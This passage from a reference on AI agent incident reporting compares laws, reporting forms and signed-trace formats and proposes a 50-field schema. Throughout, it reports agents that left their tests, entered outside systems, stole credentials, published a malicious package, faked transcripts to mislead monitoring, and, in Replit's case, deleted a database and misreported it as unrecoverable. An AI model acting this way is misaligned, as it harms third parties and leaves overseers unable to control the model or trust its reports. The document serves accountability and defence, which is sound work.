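| EU AI Act, Article 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Provider of a high-risk system, usually to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | None listed in the Article; draft template includes administrative information and system data | None named in the Article |
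| EU code of practice | Provider of a systemic-risk model, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Seven items at first, then root cause and patterns | Timeline: dates and chain of events; the rest is free text |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer, to Cal OES | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Date, reasons, short statement, internal use | All free text |
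| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developer, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger | Same four as California | All free text |
| CISA form | Federal civilian agencies must report; others may | Set separately for agencies; none for others | Type of incident; activity in ATT&CK terms | Fixed terms for attack techniques, not for authorised scope |
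| CIRCIA rule (pending) | Certain infrastructure organisations, to CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Not final | Not final |

The free-text entries let the reporter decide which details to include. Suppose Anthropic had needed to report the Opus 4.7 break-in to California. It could have given the date, ticked "internal use" and written that a model had accessed a real company's systems during a security test. That report would be true but would omit the open internet connection and the fictional target with almost the same name as a real company. Another laboratory would need those details to check its own tests.

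A report under the EU code would reveal more, because the chain of events must include a starting point and the root cause analysis must cover the inputs and any failed safeguards. But a provider could still describe the chain in a paragraph. Start and end dates are not a useful timeline for an attack in which agents took 7,677 recorded actions in one day.

California and New York could probably improve their forms without new legislation, since both laws list what a form must include but don't bar additional fields. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and that the state's early choices are likely to shape how it manages AI risks for years. Adding fields for permissions and tool calls now would take little effort.

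### One break-in under every rule

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, a US laboratory discovers that one of its agents left a test over the weekend, entered a European manufacturer's server and read some files. The agent changed nothing, and the laboratory has stopped it. The agent's model is unreleased but large enough to count as a frontier model, and the laboratory has signed the EU code.

| Rule | Does a duty arise? | Deciding facts |
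|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No | The high-risk rules don't apply yet, and a test agent is unlikely to be a high-risk system |
| EU code | Possibly, by 6 March | Whether the rules cover the unreleased model, and whether the breach is "serious" |
| SB 53 | Probably not; if so, by 16 March | Whether the agent deceived the laboratory in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | Probably not; if so, by 4 March | The same, and whether the model has a link to New York |
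| CISA form | No, but the laboratory may file | It is not a federal agency |
| CIRCIA | Probably not | Whether the rule is in effect, and whether the laboratory itself suffered a qualifying incident |
| NIS2 | For the manufacturer, probably not | Whether NIS2 covers it, and whether the access could have severely disrupted its services |
| EU data protection law | For the manufacturer, possibly, within 72 hours | Whether the files held personal data |

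The EU code is the hardest to apply. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but act legal writes that the code's duties cover a model's entire lifecycle. Coverage may depend on whether the agent runs on a new version of a model the laboratory already sells in Europe. It is also unclear whether the event is a serious incident. None of the Act's four harms has obviously occurred, but the code's five-day category explicitly includes cyberattacks. A cautious laboratory would report by 6 March, since the first report can be incomplete.

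In the United States, the victim's location does not affect whether a laboratory must report an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) explains that SB 53 has no territorial limit, while the RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Whether the agent deceived the laboratory matters a lot. Both laws might require a report if the agent hid its internet connection from the laboratory's monitoring, but neither would if it copied every file on the server in plain view of the monitors.

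The most serious gap in these rules is that none requires the laboratory to tell the manufacturer. The US agencies' practices recommend telling victims and reporting to NIST and the NSA, but both steps are voluntary. The manufacturer's own deadlines start only when it becomes aware of the breach, and neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed anything. If the laboratory took 81 days to make contact, as in Philadelphia, the manufacturer would then have 72 hours to notify its data protection authority. Both companies could meet all their deadlines, and the people named in the files might still hear nothing for almost three months.

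The result would be different if the server had belonged to a hospital and the intrusion had crashed equipment and injured a patient. The laboratory would then probably have to report to California, New York and the AI Office, even if the agent had taken the same actions.

### Should a harmless break-in count?

Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, thinks California should have adopted his original, broader bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. OpenAI also wants a stronger law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed in August 2026 that California require developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The imaginary break-in fits that description, but the proposal, as Engadget quotes it,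 would only require developers to monitor. Unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect the break-in and not have to report it.

The Frontier Model Forum would keep near misses out of mandatory reporting and have companies share them voluntarily. It worries that broad definitions would bury the important reports and make companies less willing to share early warnings. This is a good objection to a vague duty to report anything concerning, but a weaker one to a duty to report every unauthorised entry into someone else's system, which is specific and fairly easy to apply. TechRadar's count of disclosed cases from July to October 2026 suggests that about 15 reached an outside party, or roughly one a week. A state office could read all the reports even if the true number were several times higher.

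The Forum's brief also dates from May, before the attack on Hugging Face. Its case for voluntary sharing would be stronger if companies had since told one another about such incidents promptly, but Google didn't disclose until September that its model had entered three companies' systems in May.

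## Formats that already exist: harm records, flaw reports and signed traces

The AI laws leave most details of an agent incident to free text, but several existing formats have fields for some of them. Harm records describe who was harmed and how, flaw reports describe what a developer needs to fix, and machine-readable traces record each step an agent took. A simple case for comparing these formats is the shop's agent that refunded a television when the shop meant it to refund only postage.

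### Harm records

The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in 2025. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared it with 11 other systems for reporting AI problems and counted 29 fields in it, seven of them required. It covers 21 of the kinds of information they looked for, such as the AI system, the harm and the people affected, more than any of the other 11. Some countries, including the Netherlands, use the framework to share information internally, but it is not a public form.

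The AI Incident Database has a public form with 19 fields, seven of them required. The form covers only nine kinds of information, but finished entries contain more because the database adds some details after submission. According to *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024), the database held 691 incidents in June 2024, drawn from news coverage and published research.

Either format could record the refund as a financial loss caused by a shop's AI agent. That record would be accurate and useful for counting such losses, but it wouldn't show whether the agent had used its own account normally or broken into someone else's. The kinds of information in the comparison don't include tool calls or permissions. The closest is "intended behavior", meaning what the system's designers expected it to do. A form with that field could at least state that the shop meant the agent to refund only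 postage.

The database's reliance on published sources also limits what it can record. Companies rarely disclose the exact model and version, so a field for them would mostly stay empty.

### FLARE-AI's short and long reports

A researcher who finds a flaw in several companies' AI products often has to fill in a different form for each company. FLARE-AI is an open-source form that produces one report and can send it to many recipients. Longpre and colleagues designed it with feedback from 49 experts at 32 organisations. People filing reports wanted few questions, but recipients wanted enough detail to act on.

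The form therefore has a short path and a long one. The short path has six required fields: who is reporting, which system, what kind of flaw, a description, the impact and the time. The long path has up to 30 fields, and the form displays only those that fit the case. Three yes-or-no questions do the sorting:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

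Answering yes to the question about abuse material ends the report and directs the reporter to specialised authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The answers to the other two questions sort reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards.

For the television, both answers would be yes, because the shop lost money and dishonest customers could learn to make the same request. The form would presumably treat the refund as a security incident, although nobody attacked anything. The question about bad intent covers whether someone *could* misuse the flaw, not whether someone did, and an attacker could probably exploit almost any agent that exceeds its scope. The US definition of a control incident requires distinguishing a planted instruction from an agent acting on its own. These answers can't do that, so the form would also need a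 field for the source of the instruction.

Among the optional fields, the session identifier matters most for agents. It lets the developer find the right log, whereas a description and an approximate time might match thousands of sessions. Developers also told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, the reporter's location and the route of access (a website, a direct connection or another company's product). Most forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

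Victims may not have any of this information. The Philadelphia police had a tip with blank contact fields and could not have named a session or even a developer. A form for agent incidents should therefore also accept the affected system's address and the exact time of contact, which developers can search for in their own logs.

### A shared core with different extensions

Bieringer and colleagues argue that neither general AI incident forms nor ordinary security forms capture attacks on AI systems well. Security catalogues list flaws in software that people can inspect and share, but a flaw in an AI model may depend on its architecture or learned weights, which the owner often keeps secret. Their proposed taxonomy draws on expert interviews and covers a system's intended purpose, supply chain and existing security measures in more detail than comparable proposals do.

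A post on the OECD's AI site, *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, explains how such details could fit with the OECD framework. It uses the example of a facial recognition camera. If the camera fails to recognise people with certain features, the report should cover the harm to those people. If burglars change their appearance to fool it, a security team also needs to know how easy the trick is, how many people know it, and which other products share the same parts. The last two affect how much to publish. When attackers already know a weakness, publishing it mostly helps defenders, but when few people know it, keeping it secret until a repair is ready may be safer.

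The OECD.AI post argues against adding these questions to every form because detailed attack documentation can obscure the essentials of a human rights case. The authors suggest a common set of fields for all incidents and extra fields only for security incidents. Alternatively, a registry could flag security incidents and handle them separately, with a clear way to transfer a case when an apparent accident turns out to involve a vulnerability. The post gives the authors' views, not the OECD's. Because the authors have worked with several members of Bieringer's team, the post is not independent support for the taxonomy.

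A common core with extensions is a sensible design, but agents need their own extension. The post divides incidents into accidents and intentional acts by an attacker. In one of its intentional examples, someone allegedly entered fraudulent prompts through a dashboard, and an AI trading agent transferred 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency. That case fits the security extension. The attack on Hugging Face fits neither category well, because no person intended it, but the victim still had intruders in its systems.

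It may not fit Bieringer and colleagues' definition either. They define an AI security incident as one that affects, or could affect, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of *an AI system* and leads to harm, but Hugging Face's servers and code repositories were mostly ordinary computing infrastructure. They treat the use of AI to attack something else as a separate topic, "offensive AI". EchoLeak would fit their taxonomy much better, because it was a flaw that would have let an attacker manipulate Copilot itself, and they also count vulnerabilities.

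### One refund in six formats

Several groups are working on standard formats for the trace itself. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes one to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The format divides a session into messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning text and system events. *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) proposes a more compact record of each action.

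OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose tools many companies use to monitor software, has naming conventions for generative AI. It records a tool call as a "span", a timed operation with a start, an end and a link to the operation that began it. Recording the call's arguments and result is optional because they may be sensitive.

| Format | What it would record about the refund | What a reader would still need |
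|---|---|---|
| OECD framework or AI Incident Database | A shop's agent caused a financial loss | The tool call and the agent's permissions |
| FLARE-AI, short path | The same, plus the kind of flaw | The session identifier |
| Security taxonomy | Probably nothing, unless somebody manipulated the agent | The whole incident |
| Birkholz and colleagues | Tool "refund", order number, $400, call identifier, result "success" | The limit to postage |
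| OpenTelemetry, default settings | Tool "refund", call identifier, start and end times | The order, the amount and the limit |
| Msebenzi | Tool "refund", coded versions of the arguments and result, outcome "executed", decision "allow" | The original arguments and the limit |

The format from Birkholz and colleagues would give an investigator the most detail. It also requires the model's identity. The call identifier links the request to its result, and an error marker makes failed calls easy to find. But the refund would appear as a successful call, because the call technically succeeded.

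The introduction to the August version of the draft mentions an agent that has authority to read files but uses its tools to change production systems. A reader can recognise this in a trace only by knowing what the agent was authorised to do. The February version has no dedicated field for that authority, though it allows operators to add fields. It also uses the label "user" for input from a person or another agent, so the label alone would not show which of them gave an instruction.

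Msebenzi comes closer to recording authority. Each record can show whether the action was allowed or denied, and whether that decision came from a user, a configured rule or a safe default. For the television, it would probably show that a configured rule allowed the refund. This is useful evidence that the shop set the permission too broadly, but it doesn't record what the shop meant to allow. The format also leaves out which model the agent used.

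### How signing and chaining expose changes

A hash is a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character changes the hash. To add a digital signature, the operator signs the data with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data.

Birkholz and colleagues put one signature on the whole record, either when the session ends or at set points during it. The signature check fails if the record was changed after signing, but it can't detect earlier changes, so an agent that runs for days needs frequent signing points.

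Msebenzi signs each action separately and links the records in a chain, with each record including the hash of the one before it. The example below uses invented hashes, much shorter than real ones, and describes the actions in plain words.

| Record | Action | Hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | Starting value for this session | 7c1 |
| 2 | Refund $400 | 7c1 | e40 |
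| 3 | Email the customer | e40 | 19b |

Suppose an employee later changes $400 to $4. Someone checking the file would proceed as follows:

1. Take each record without its signature and put it into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't affect the hash.
2. Calculate the hash. Record 2 now gives, say, 5d2.
3. Compare it with the hash stored in the next record. Record 3 still has e40, so the chain is broken.
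4. Check each signature with the operator's public key. The signature on record 2 no longer matches its contents.

Deleting record 2 would also break the chain, because record 3 would then follow a record whose hash, 7c1, doesn't match the one stored in record 3. An employee with the private key could sign a new version of record 2, but would then have to rewrite record 3 and everything after it. The result would pass every check unless somebody outside had kept a copy of the original or its latest hash. Msebenzi therefore suggests putting the latest hash in a public log that nobody can edit undetected.

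Deleting the last records is easier, because the ones that remain still link correctly. The format allows a signed checkpoint at the end that gives the number of records and the final hash. But the checkpoint is optional, so an employee could delete it too, and a checker who didn't expect one would see nothing wrong.

The check can return valid, invalid or unverifiable. Msebenzi classes a broken chain as unverifiable, along with a public key that the checker couldn't download. A broken chain, which may mean that someone deleted evidence, would therefore get the same label as a website outage. The draft also lets software give a more specific reason, and any incident report that relies on the check should include that reason.

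### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who signed a record but does not guarantee that its contents are true, as Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge in their draft. If the harness failed to record the refund, the operator would sign a chain that went straight from the order lookup to the email, and every link and signature would still be valid. IETF slides presenting the draft therefore overstate what it offers when they promise "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior".

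False entries would also pass a signature check. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Signing those transcripts afterwards would have protected the false version from later changes. Birkholz and colleagues warn that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. Their format has a separate field for the software that made the record, which helps a reader judge whether the agent could have interfered.

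Msebenzi requires operators to record blocked, refused and failed actions as well as successful ones, and to report any failure to record. Nobody can confirm from the chain alone that an operator followed these rules. The times come from the operator's clock, so the chain shows the order in which the records were linked but not when each action happened.

Checking the trace against records from another system can fill some of these gaps. The payment system would have its own entry for the $400 refund, with its own timestamp. If the trace has no matching call, either the trace is incomplete or someone else made the refund.

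### Pointing to a trace without publishing it

A trace may contain customers' details, passwords and access keys, so attaching it to a report could cause a second leak. A short report can point to the trace instead. For the refund, it might read:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Summary | At 14:02 UTC on 3 March, the agent refunded a $400 television. The shop had authorised it to refund only postage. |
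| Trace | Session 7F3A, tool call 2 |
| Hash | The hash of the complete trace |
| Holder | The shop |
| Who may see it | The payment company and the regulator, on request |
| Kept until | 3 March of the following year |

A regulator who later obtains the trace can calculate its hash and compare it with the one in the report. If the hashes match, the shop has supplied the same trace it had when it wrote the report. FLARE-AI's session identifier already shows which log the report refers to, but not whether anyone has changed that log.

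Birkholz and colleagues' format suits this approach because the signature can be stored separately from the record. The format also allows a short summary next to the signature, containing the session identifier, start time and hash. The signature doesn't cover that summary, so a careful reader would check it against the signed record.

Publishing the hash of a whole trace reveals almost nothing about its contents, but the hash of a single short entry can let someone work out the entry. If a tool's only argument were a refund amount, anyone could hash every plausible amount and see which one matched. Msebenzi's format stores hashes of individual arguments and results, so those hashes may not hide simple values.

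Removing a customer's name from the trace also changes its hash, so a report should list separate hashes for the full trace and the redacted copy, and identify who made the redactions. Another IETF draft, on agent sessions, would place the trace inside a broader conversation record that has its own rules for identifying the parties and redacting data.

None of this helps if the holder deletes the trace. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping records for at least 12 months.

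### How ready each format is

| Format | Status |
|---|---|
| OECD framework | Published in 2025; some governments use it internally; the standards bodies ETSI and ISO are considering building on it, according to the OECD.AI post |
| AI Incident Database | In public use |
| FLARE-AI | Open-source code and an early demonstration site; several organisations have agreed to receive reports |
| Security taxonomy | A proposal for discussion |
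| Birkholz and colleagues | Internet draft; first version February 2026, second version 31 August 2026 |
| Msebenzi | Internet draft by one person, dated 28 July 2026 |
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | Usable, but the project still labelled them as in development in 2025 |

FLARE-AI's designers tested early versions with security researchers, who filed reports on real flaws they had already found. The tests exposed confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the designers fixed. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They say the form is not currently a tool for meeting legal reporting duties, because it doesn't format reports for particular regulators.

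Internet drafts are the least settled of these formats. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it. The IETF has endorsed neither draft. Birkholz and colleagues say the February version's section on tracing lines of code to a session had not been tested on real data. Msebenzi says one of his format's most useful features, a link from each action to the approval that allowed it, does not work yet. The link would let anyone check whether the agent did exactly what someone had approved, but in the existing software its field contains only the record's own hash.

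IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* shows some interest from others in Birkholz and colleagues' format. The draft on agent sessions depends on it, and a proposed architecture for auditing how agents delegate work cites it, but both are also drafts. A company can borrow the field names now, but a contract requiring traces to follow "the IETF standard" for agent records would refer to a standard that does not exist.

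## One schema assembled from the cases, and a report filled in

None of the formats described so far would record the television refund in full. The schema below combines their fields with the ones that the incidents of 2025 and 2026 showed were missing. It was made for this reference, and no company, regulator or standards body has adopted it.

It also draws on Agent Axiom's *Incident Record and Postmortem Linkage Schema*, part of an online book on running agents, which describes a minimal record for an operator's own use. The record links an incident to the trace, the approval, the account that carried out the action and the changes made afterwards. It also includes an idempotency key, which lets a tool recognise a repeated request. If the shop's agent sent its refund request twice because the first reply got lost, the key would help show whether the customer received $400 or $800. The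 sample record gives the time of detection but not of the agent's first action, so a reader would need the trace to calculate the delay.

### Fifty fields in eleven groups

A company can file the 16 core fields, shown in bold, within days and add the other 34 as it learns more. The last column gives each field's disclosure tier: the public, affected parties, or a regulator or other trusted body. The regulator sees every field, whatever its tier.

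| Group | Fields | Permitted values | Case that shows the need | Schemes that ask for some of it | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report identity and versions | **Report number, version and stage**; **reporter and contact**; changes since the last version | Stage: initial, update, final | OpenAI published its Hugging Face account in instalments, with corrections | EU code; Agent Axiom | Public, except contact details |
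| Event class | **Kind of event**; **harm**; setting; source of the instruction | Kind: system entered, data taken, data changed or deleted, message sent, payment made, code published, other. Harm: realised, near miss. Setting: training, test, internal use, product. Source: operator, outside attacker, another agent, none found | An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications on a live site | OECD framework; FLARE-AI; California and New York (internal use) | Public |
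| Agent configuration | **Developer and operator**; **exact model**; harness version and settings; each safeguard; who wrote the instructions, set up the network, watched and could stop the run | Model: version or permanent code name. Safeguard: on, off, triggered | AISI tested seven models with their hacking filters off | Ezell and colleagues; FLARE-AI; Birkholz and colleagues | Public; settings to a regulator |
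| Authority | Permissions granted; authorised scope; scope as stated to the agent; **credentials obtained**; **access used** | Scope: quoted text, with its date or place in the run. Credential: type, source, owner | Anthropic told Opus 4.7 it had no internet access, but it did | SAFE (permissions and credentials); Ezell and colleagues (how the agent got access) | Public; details of credentials to their owners |
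| Tools | Tool, version and supplier; arguments and result of each out-of-scope call; account behind each call; refusals and approvals | Result: succeeded, failed, blocked. Refused or approved by: harness, outside service, named person | Opus 4.6 could not give up because a command was broken | Ezell and colleagues; Agent Axiom; Birkholz and colleagues; Msebenzi | Affected parties; redacted version public |
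| Number and links of agents | Number of agents; number of actions and peak rate; launched by; received instructions from | Numbers with their unit and source log. Links: identifiers assigned by the harness | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and some gave others assignments | OpenTelemetry (which operation began another) | Numbers public; links to a regulator |
| Timeline | **First contact with each affected system**; **discovery**; first out-of-scope action; first harm; alerts and decisions | Time, time zone, precision, whose clock. Basis: logged, estimated | OpenAI's staff saw an alert on 27 June and let the run continue | EU code; Agent Axiom (detection) | Public; staff names to a regulator |
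| Effects on others | **Affected parties**; **effects on each**; **date each was notified**; severity | Party: name or reference number. Effect: attempted, confirmed. Severity: a level on a published scale | Anthropic's and OpenAI's models may have attacked the same website | OECD framework; EU code | Affected parties; public version with reference numbers |
| Containment and recovery | **Agent stopped**; **credentials revoked**; data restored; integrity checked; copies held by others; irreversible effects; remaining risk; verified by; restart decision | Restored: fully, partly, not at all. Integrity checked: yes, not yet, no longer possible | Replit's agent wrongly said a database was gone for good | US agencies' practices; Agent Axiom (containment) | Affected parties; summary public |
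| Causes | Each suspected cause; confidence and evidence; marks given in training | Type: system, contextual, cognitive, organisational. Confidence: tested, supported, suspected, ruled out. Marks: rewarded, penalised, mixed, not checked | Anthropic revised its explanation for Mythos 5 | Ezell and colleagues; EU code | Public |
| Evidence and its gaps | **Holder of the trace and deletion date**; what the log covers and misses; whether the agent could alter it; hash | Reasoning text: verbatim, paraphrased, interpreted. Agent could alter the log: yes, no | The Philadelphia police heard of a tip after 81 days, when many logs have nine days left | US agencies' practices; Birkholz and colleagues; Msebenzi | Holder and hash public; the trace to a regulator |

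The fields for authorised scope and for instructions passed between agents have the least precedent. An operator could fill in every existing form without stating what it had meant the agent to do.

### Why these 16 come first

Most of the core fields record which agent, accounts and systems were involved and when, which a victim needs to know to search its own logs. The report number lets two companies refer to the same event, and the deletion date shows a victim or regulator how long they have to ask for the trace.

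The first out-of-scope action is not in the core, although it matters a great deal later. OpenAI eventually traced its agents' behaviour to a file from 20 April, which nobody could have been expected to find in the first few days. The number of agents can also wait, because a victim can start revoking keys without knowing whether seven agents used them or 700. Causes come last, because a company that tries to explain an incident in its first report will probably have to correct itself.

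Anthropic's account of 30 July suggests the core fields are realistic to fill in. Six days after discovering that Mythos 5 had published a malicious package, Anthropic had filled in 13 of the 16 fields at least in part. The account omitted the time of first contact with each affected system, how the agent's run ended, and whether anyone had revoked the stolen credentials.

### Unknown, not logged and withheld

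Every field also accepts three values for a missing answer. Each comes with a short explanation.

| Value | Meaning | What the reporter adds |
|---|---|---|
| Not logged | No system recorded the fact | Which log should have held it |
| Unknown | Someone looked and could not establish it | What they checked |
| Withheld | The reporter knows but is not telling this audience | The reason, and who can see it |

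"Not applicable" is a real answer, so it doesn't belong with these. Later fields stay off the form until someone has worked on them, so that reports don't list something as "unknown" when nobody has looked into it yet.

When a report leaves a field blank, readers cannot tell why the information is missing or how to get it. For example, a report might omit the time when an agent published a package. If the operator's harness did not log the time, the registry may still have the upload time, and the operator needs better logging. If the operator found two conflicting logs, a third party's record might settle the question. If the operator is withholding the time, a regulator can ask for it.

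Blanks can also distort statistics. If 60 of 100 reports give a detection lag and 40 leave the field empty, the median of the published lags is about the 30th shortest. If the other 40 companies withheld their lags because all of them were longer than the published ones, the true median is about the 50th shortest. The published median may be about right if those companies just had poor logs. A researcher who knew how many of the 40 had entered "withheld" could at least judge how far off the published median might be.

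*Incident 1628* (2026), an AI Incident Database entry on the malicious package, dates the incident to 30 July, the day of the first public disclosure, because Anthropic had not disclosed when it occurred. The editors explained this clearly in a note, but anyone who used only the date would conclude that Anthropic had discovered the incident six days before it happened. The entry also lists the package registry, PyPI, among the AI systems involved, perhaps because the format has no better place for an ordinary service that an agent used.

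An outsider who fills in the schema from public sources usually can't tell which of the three values applies, so they need a fourth, "not disclosed". The company itself should never use it.

### Three measures to calculate from the fields

Software can calculate three measures from a completed record, which saves reporters from choosing a flattering definition:

- **Detection lag** is the time from the first out-of-scope action to its discovery by someone able to respond.
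- **Containment time** is the time from that discovery until the agent has stopped and can no longer use any access it obtained.
- **Actions before containment** is the number of actions that all the agents involved took from the first out-of-scope action until containment.

PyPI already publishes similar figures for attacks that don't involve agents. Its report on a malicious release of LiteLLM, a popular Python package, gives 1 hour 19 minutes from upload to the first user's report, another 1 hour 12 minutes until PyPI had quarantined the release, and a total of 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI, 2026). The two intervals add up to a minute less than the total, presumably because of rounding, so a record should contain the time of each event as well as the intervals.

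None of these measures indicates how much damage an incident did. PyPI estimates that people install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute and that 40–50% of those installs fetch the latest version. At that rate, a malicious release available for an hour would be installed roughly 40,000 to 50,000 times. Mythos 5's package was available for almost an hour but ran on 15 systems.

An agent may also stop before anyone discovers what it did. Its containment time would then be negative, which is meaningless, so the record should use "ended before discovery" instead. Any credentials it took may still work, so the record also needs a separate entry for the time until their owner revokes them.

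### The package on 15 systems

The table fills in the core fields for Mythos 5's package. The entries come from Anthropic's July account, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), and the AI Incident Database. Anthropic has also released the transcript, which may settle some of the open points.

| Core field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report number, version and stage | 1628 in the AI Incident Database; update, corrected 10 September 2026 |
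| Reporter and contact | Anthropic |
| Kind of event | Code published; data taken; system entered |
| Harm | Realised |
| Developer and operator | Anthropic developed the model and ran the test; Irregular built the environment |
| Exact model | Claude Mythos 5; training snapshot not disclosed |
| Credentials obtained | Some from inside the exercise, which gave internet access; a security vendor's, type not disclosed |
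| Access used | The internet, an email provider, PyPI, the vendor's live database |
| First contact with each affected system | Not disclosed |
| Discovery | 24 July 2026, by Anthropic |
| Affected parties | Owners of 15 systems, all believed to be security vendors; names not disclosed |
| Effects on each | One vendor: credentials taken and database entered. Others: code ran; further effects not disclosed |
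| Date each was notified | Anthropic wrote to the vendor on 27 July; dates for the owners of the other 14 systems not disclosed |
| Agent stopped | Session timed out; time not disclosed |
| Credentials revoked | Not disclosed |
| Holder of the trace and deletion date | Anthropic; deletion date not disclosed |

The missing snapshot matters because Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. Only the first version's training included exercises designed to teach the model appropriate boundaries, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. Anthropic released the second, partly because its employees found it much more usable, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. An investigator would want to know which version took the test, but the accounts give only the name "Claude Mythos 5".

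The excerpt below shows part of the timeline and recovery groups in machine-readable form. The action numbers come from Anthropic's chart of the run.

```
first_out_of_scope_action:
  event: reaches the internet
  action_number: 30
  time: not disclosed
package_published:
  action_numbers: 1395-1450
  versions: 3
  time: not disclosed
package_removed:
  by: PyPI, automatically
  time_online: under 1 hour
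  correction: first given as about 90 minutes
agent_stopped:
  how: session timed out
  action_number: 1881
  time: not disclosed
discovery:
  by: Anthropic
  date: 2026-07-24
```

The detection lag depends on which discovery counts. PyPI's security systems caught the package within an hour, but PyPI could only remove the package, not stop the agent. Anthropic, which could have stopped the agent, did not discover the incident until 24 July. Anthropic dates the earliest of its three July incidents to April, so this one happened no earlier than 1 April, and the lag until Anthropic's discovery was at most 114 days and possibly much shorter.

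The containment time for the agent is "ended before discovery", and for the stolen credentials it is not disclosed.

The number of actions before containment depends on where the count starts.

| Starting point | Action number | Actions until the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches the internet | 30 | 1,851 |
| It starts trying email providers | 85 | 1,796 |
| It starts publishing the package | 1,395 | 486 |

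The first is the best starting point, because Anthropic had not meant the agent to have any internet access. The last row is still useful for assessing PyPI's response. According to Anthropic, each of the seven runs in its four incidents took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. At a steady pace, 486 actions would take between two and a half and nine hours, so the agent was probably still working well after PyPI had removed its package. It used the vendor's credentials and was preparing another malicious package when the session ended.

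The unit being counted is also uncertain. Anthropic numbers the actions up to 1,881 but equates three cases with 1% of all actions, which would make the total about 300. The smaller total may leave out actions without relevant reasoning text. A field for the unit would have prevented the confusion.

### What stays undisclosed

Seven of the 16 core fields have a full answer, seven have a partial one, and two have none (the time of first contact and whether anyone revoked the credentials). Seven of the 34 later fields also have no answer in Anthropic's accounts:

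- the version and settings of the harness
- the agent's tools and who supplied them
- whether the vendor had any data to restore
- whether anyone checked the vendor's database for changes
- who verified the recovery
- whether the agent could have altered its own log
- a hash of the trace

That leaves nine of 50 fields without an answer, which is a good result for a voluntary disclosure. Deciding whether an answer is partial or full takes judgement, and another reader might classify two or three fields differently, so the exact count is less certain than the pattern. Anthropic's September account is unusually thorough on why the agent acted as it did, but it includes very little about when things happened or how the victims recovered, which the people who ran the package would need to know first.

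Two of the missing details matter to outsiders who may have installed the package. Corgea, a security company, notes that Anthropic's July disclosure did not name the package, so people cannot search their installation records for it. Anthropic also does not explain how it counted the 15 systems. If it relied on what the package sent back, it would have missed any system whose firewall blocked the message, and the owners of those systems would need the name to check for themselves. PyPI had already removed the package by the time of the disclosure, so publishing its name would probably have done little harm.

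The report also omits the affected vendor's name. Anthropic has a better reason for this omission, since the vendor may not want its customers to learn of the breach from someone else's report. But leaving out the name puts other vendors under suspicion. The day after the disclosure, Sharma (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Incident* that his company, StepSecurity, was not the one affected and that Anthropic had confirmed this in writing. Giving the victim a reference number would not have spared StepSecurity from having to issue this denial, but a trusted body that knew the name could have answered such questions for everyone.

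### A near miss

In August, Anthropic reported that models in its internal tests had exploited mistakes in its sandbox setup without compromising anything outside. If one of those mistakes had let a model reach another company's systems, there might have been a fourth disclosure that summer.

Four core fields do not apply to a near miss: first contact with each affected system, affected parties, effects on each, and date of notification. The remaining 12 work well enough. But the schema has no field for what prevented the harm, which is the most useful fact about a near miss. A near-miss report should therefore have one extra field, with the values "a control that worked as intended", "another person or organisation", "chance" and the usual three for missing answers. When an AISI test agent tried to get malicious code into a public project, a human maintainer refused it, so the value would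 be "another person or organisation". For a false tip that ended up in a spam folder, it would be "chance".

The schema also needs a limit on what counts as a near miss. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, Anthropic found the model taking reckless, dishonest or destructive actions and justifying them on the grounds that the website or application was fake. At that rate, a million episodes would produce about 250 reports. The websites in those tasks were fake, so the model could not have harmed anyone, and a rate is more informative than 250 forms. A sensible rule would require a separate report only if the agent had, or nearly had, a way to affect real systems or people. Repeated uses of the same misconfiguration could go in one report that gives the count.

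### One user's deleted database

After Replit's agent deleted his database, Lemkin could have filled in most of the core fields himself. He knew what had happened, when he found out, which system it affected and whether the data had been restored. He probably couldn't have given the exact model or the date on which Replit would delete the trace, and he could have filled in almost none of the fields on configuration and tools. Replit had much of that information.

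One form for both users and developers would work badly. A user should only have to file something like FLARE-AI's six required fields, plus a session identifier if there is one. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI's users can already include a conversation ID when they report a problem. The developer or the company hosting the agent can then fill in the remaining core fields. It should complete the later fields only if the damage is serious or the same fault appears in several reports, because 50 fields would be too many for an incident in which one user lost an afternoon.

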